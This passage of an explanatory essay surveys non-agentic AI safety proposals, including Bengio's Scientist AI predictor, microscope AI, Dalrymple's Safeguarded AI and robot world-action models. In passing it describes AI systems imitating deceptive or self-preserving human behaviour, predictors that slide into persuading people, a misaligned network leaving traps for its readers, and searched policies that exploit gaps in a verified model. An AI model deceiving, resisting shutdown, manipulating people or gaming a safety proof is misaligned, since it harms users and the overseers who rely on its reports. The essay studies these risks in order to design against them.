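LeCun's system is still an agent. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed leaving out the agent altogether. Their "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference system that uses the theories to answer questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea into a formal argument about a Predictor that estimates the probability of any statement y, given some context x. Training moves it towards

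P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is its prior and D_n is a fixed set of n training examples. Its target is therefore what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing the data.

A language model trained on the same data would learn to write as people do. To prevent this, developers first convert the text into records of who said what, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" becomes "a blog post asserted that Sydney is the capital of Australia". A second component, the Explainer, must then include the claim itself among the possible explanations for the assertion, and the Predictor gives the claim its own probability. A user can then ask whether the claim is true instead of what a person would write. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, argues that this also removes the incentive to imitate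 the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour found in human writing.

The approach addresses the main difficulty with reading beliefs from language models, but part of its solution relies on an assumption. Most topics have many assertions and few direct measurements, so the probability the model assigns to "X is true" might come to represent what careful writers believe. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to favor true claims because a single fact can explain many people's statements, but they present this as a premise that researchers would have to test.

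The other main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training may penalise the Predictor for inaccurate forecasts but never for what those forecasts cause. Developers therefore can't feed the results of its answers back into the same training run, or choose between versions by how well they perform after release.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves one step up or down at a time, and published predictions affect which way it goes. If up and down are mirror images, a consequence-invariant Predictor can't drive the number to 5 from every starting point, because any push towards 5 on one side of zero must be matched by an equal push towards −5 on the other. It could still drive the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on an outcome having an equally likely counterpart.

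Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if C is assumed to be finite, but the result is reassuring only if C × R is small. The paper gives reasons to expect this but no way to calculate either number. Its example of how small R might be is a Predictor that screens a chatbot's replies and has to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each miss had an independent probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). But a network's errors are rarely independent, and a single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause every miss. According to the paper, the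 theorem does not assume independence, so the value of R remains an open question.

Goals might return to this design by any of the three routes. Someone could choose the data so that even an ideal reasoner would give harmful answers, a case the paper explicitly excludes. Customers will want useful answers, and a company that kept whichever version they preferred would be selecting for the consequences of those answers. Finally, a Predictor that models people has to represent their plans. The Explainer is meant to put such reasoning into words that people can check, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it never puts into words.

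The Predictor isn't meant to act, so any agent built from it needs additional software. In the proposed system, that software uses the Predictor's estimates to block outputs that would make a harm much more likely, but people still have to specify the harm. The design also needs large-scale tests. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

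### Reading predictors or agents

Microscope AI has simpler training requirements, since it needs only an ordinary predictor whose internals people can study. In the discussion of the proposal, Olah said that reinforcement-learning agents raise a much wider range of accident concerns than networks trained only to predict.

Several commenters questioned whether this was a reason to avoid inspecting agents, since someone could train an agent, disconnect it from anything it could control, and then inspect it as they would a predictor. One commenter suggested that a very large network trained offline might be more dangerous than an agent that controls something, because the agent's faults could show up while it was still small and weak.

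Another suggestion was to limit what the network could learn about people, for example by training it only on an abstract game that requires general intelligence. Without that knowledge, it could not prepare an attack aimed at them. Byrnes replied that such a network would also be much less useful, since it would know nothing about the causes of Alzheimer's disease. He half-joked about training a network in an underground bunker, cutting the power and digging it up to read its world model. He thought even this might not stop a misaligned system from leaving traps for anyone who read the model.

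Ruthenis points out a problem with rewarding a predictor for its answers. Developers usually reward it for finding a particular fact in its world model and expressing that fact in a form people can use, rather than for having a good world model. For a very capable system, this translation might itself require general planning, and explaining something to people may be close to convincing them of it. Developers also can't simply penalise any planning they find inside the network, because a world model has to include people, who plan. Reading the network's internals avoids some of the pressure to persuade, but training still has to score some output.

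A network trained only on observations also learns a policy of a kind, namely that of whoever produced the data. Suppose it watches people in the four-state environment who choose a and b equally often, but can't see their choices. Its best prediction is that x will follow s with probability

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

This is correct for those people, but it doesn't show what either action does. A predictor's knowledge can depend on other people's goals even though the predictor has no reward to remove.

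### World models that people can check

Another objection to microscope AI is that a useful neural network will always contain more than anyone understands. A reader could understand many of its features and miss the one that matters. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, shares this concern and suggests two ways around it.

One option is to have a program called a model checker prove that a network has some property. The proof covers the whole network, including the parts nobody understands, and people need to trust only a small program that checks the proof. The other option is to use only as much of the learned world model as people can understand. Dalrymple thinks this is feasible for world models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best policy is far beyond human understanding.

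Dalrymple's "open agency architecture" combines the two. People and AI systems build a world model that human experts fully understand, and people specify which outcomes to avoid. Other AI systems then search for a policy, and a model checker proves that it avoids those outcomes in the model. The policy can remain opaque because its safety does not depend on anyone reading it. Dalrymple has since developed the approach under the name Safeguarded AI.

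The proof is only as reliable as the model and the specification. A powerful search may find policies that are safe in the model because the model leaves something out. Dalrymple would reduce this risk by having the model give ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, so that a policy must be safe across the whole range. One commenter replied that finding a suitable policy might be nearly as hard as building and aligning a general AI.

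Ruthenis has also moved from extracting a world model to building one. The *Research Agenda* proposes compressing a large body of data into the shortest description in a language people can read, such as Python. Including an opaque neural network would make the description much longer, because every weight would add to its length. The shortest program might still be very hard to read, and Ruthenis expects some difficulty. When the agenda appeared, work had barely begun on one of its three main subproblems, how to divide raw data into sets from which abstractions can be learned. Ruthenis also warns that a process powerful enough to find such a description could be dangerous.

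### Prediction and action in one robot model

Robotics has recently moved towards combining prediction and action. World-action models learn to predict both what a robot will see and what it should do. *Physical AI* (2026) describes Cosmos Policy as putting actions, future observations and values in one model. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) only predicts the results of actions it is given, but its developers plan to extend it to also generate actions.

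Separate video and action models have practical advantages. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) explains that developers can train a video model on large amounts of ordinary video and a smaller action model on scarce robot data. A joint model has to learn detailed images and precise movements together, and the two objectives may conflict.

Ye, Ge and colleagues nevertheless chose a single model for NVIDIA's DreamZero (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026) because they expected it to match actions to predicted video more closely. The 14-billion-parameter model starts from a network already trained on web video. In tests with new tasks and environments, it made on average more than twice as much progress as the best earlier models that map images and instructions directly to actions. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or another robot, without action labels,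 improved its performance on unseen tasks by over 42%. Knowledge of how things move can therefore transfer between bodies even when it shares a network with the policy.

In principle, a joint model still contains the two kinds of information separately. If h is the history, g the task, a the action and o′ the next observation, then

p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g).

The first factor on the right is the policy, and the second describes what the action does. In the four-state example, a model that also saw the actions would learn that people both choose a and reach x with probability 0.35. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of choosing a gives 0.7, the correct probability of reaching x after choosing a. This works only for actions that appear in the data, and only if the people choosing them had no relevant information that the model lacked.

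DreamZero is harder to use this way. It predicts video from an instruction and then matches actions to that video, so the video shows what should happen if the robot follows its own plan. Its standard training also adds the same amount of noise to the video and the actions, so predicting the video for a known action would be unlike its training examples.

Some joint models don't predict the future once they are in use. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but generates only actions afterwards, and it performs about as well as models that generate both. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that Fast-WAM's developers found most of the benefit came from learning to predict video rather than from predicting it while acting. In this case, the world model contributes mainly by shaping the representation that the policy uses. To find out what the robot expects, a researcher would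 have to run the unused video predictor or examine the network's activations.
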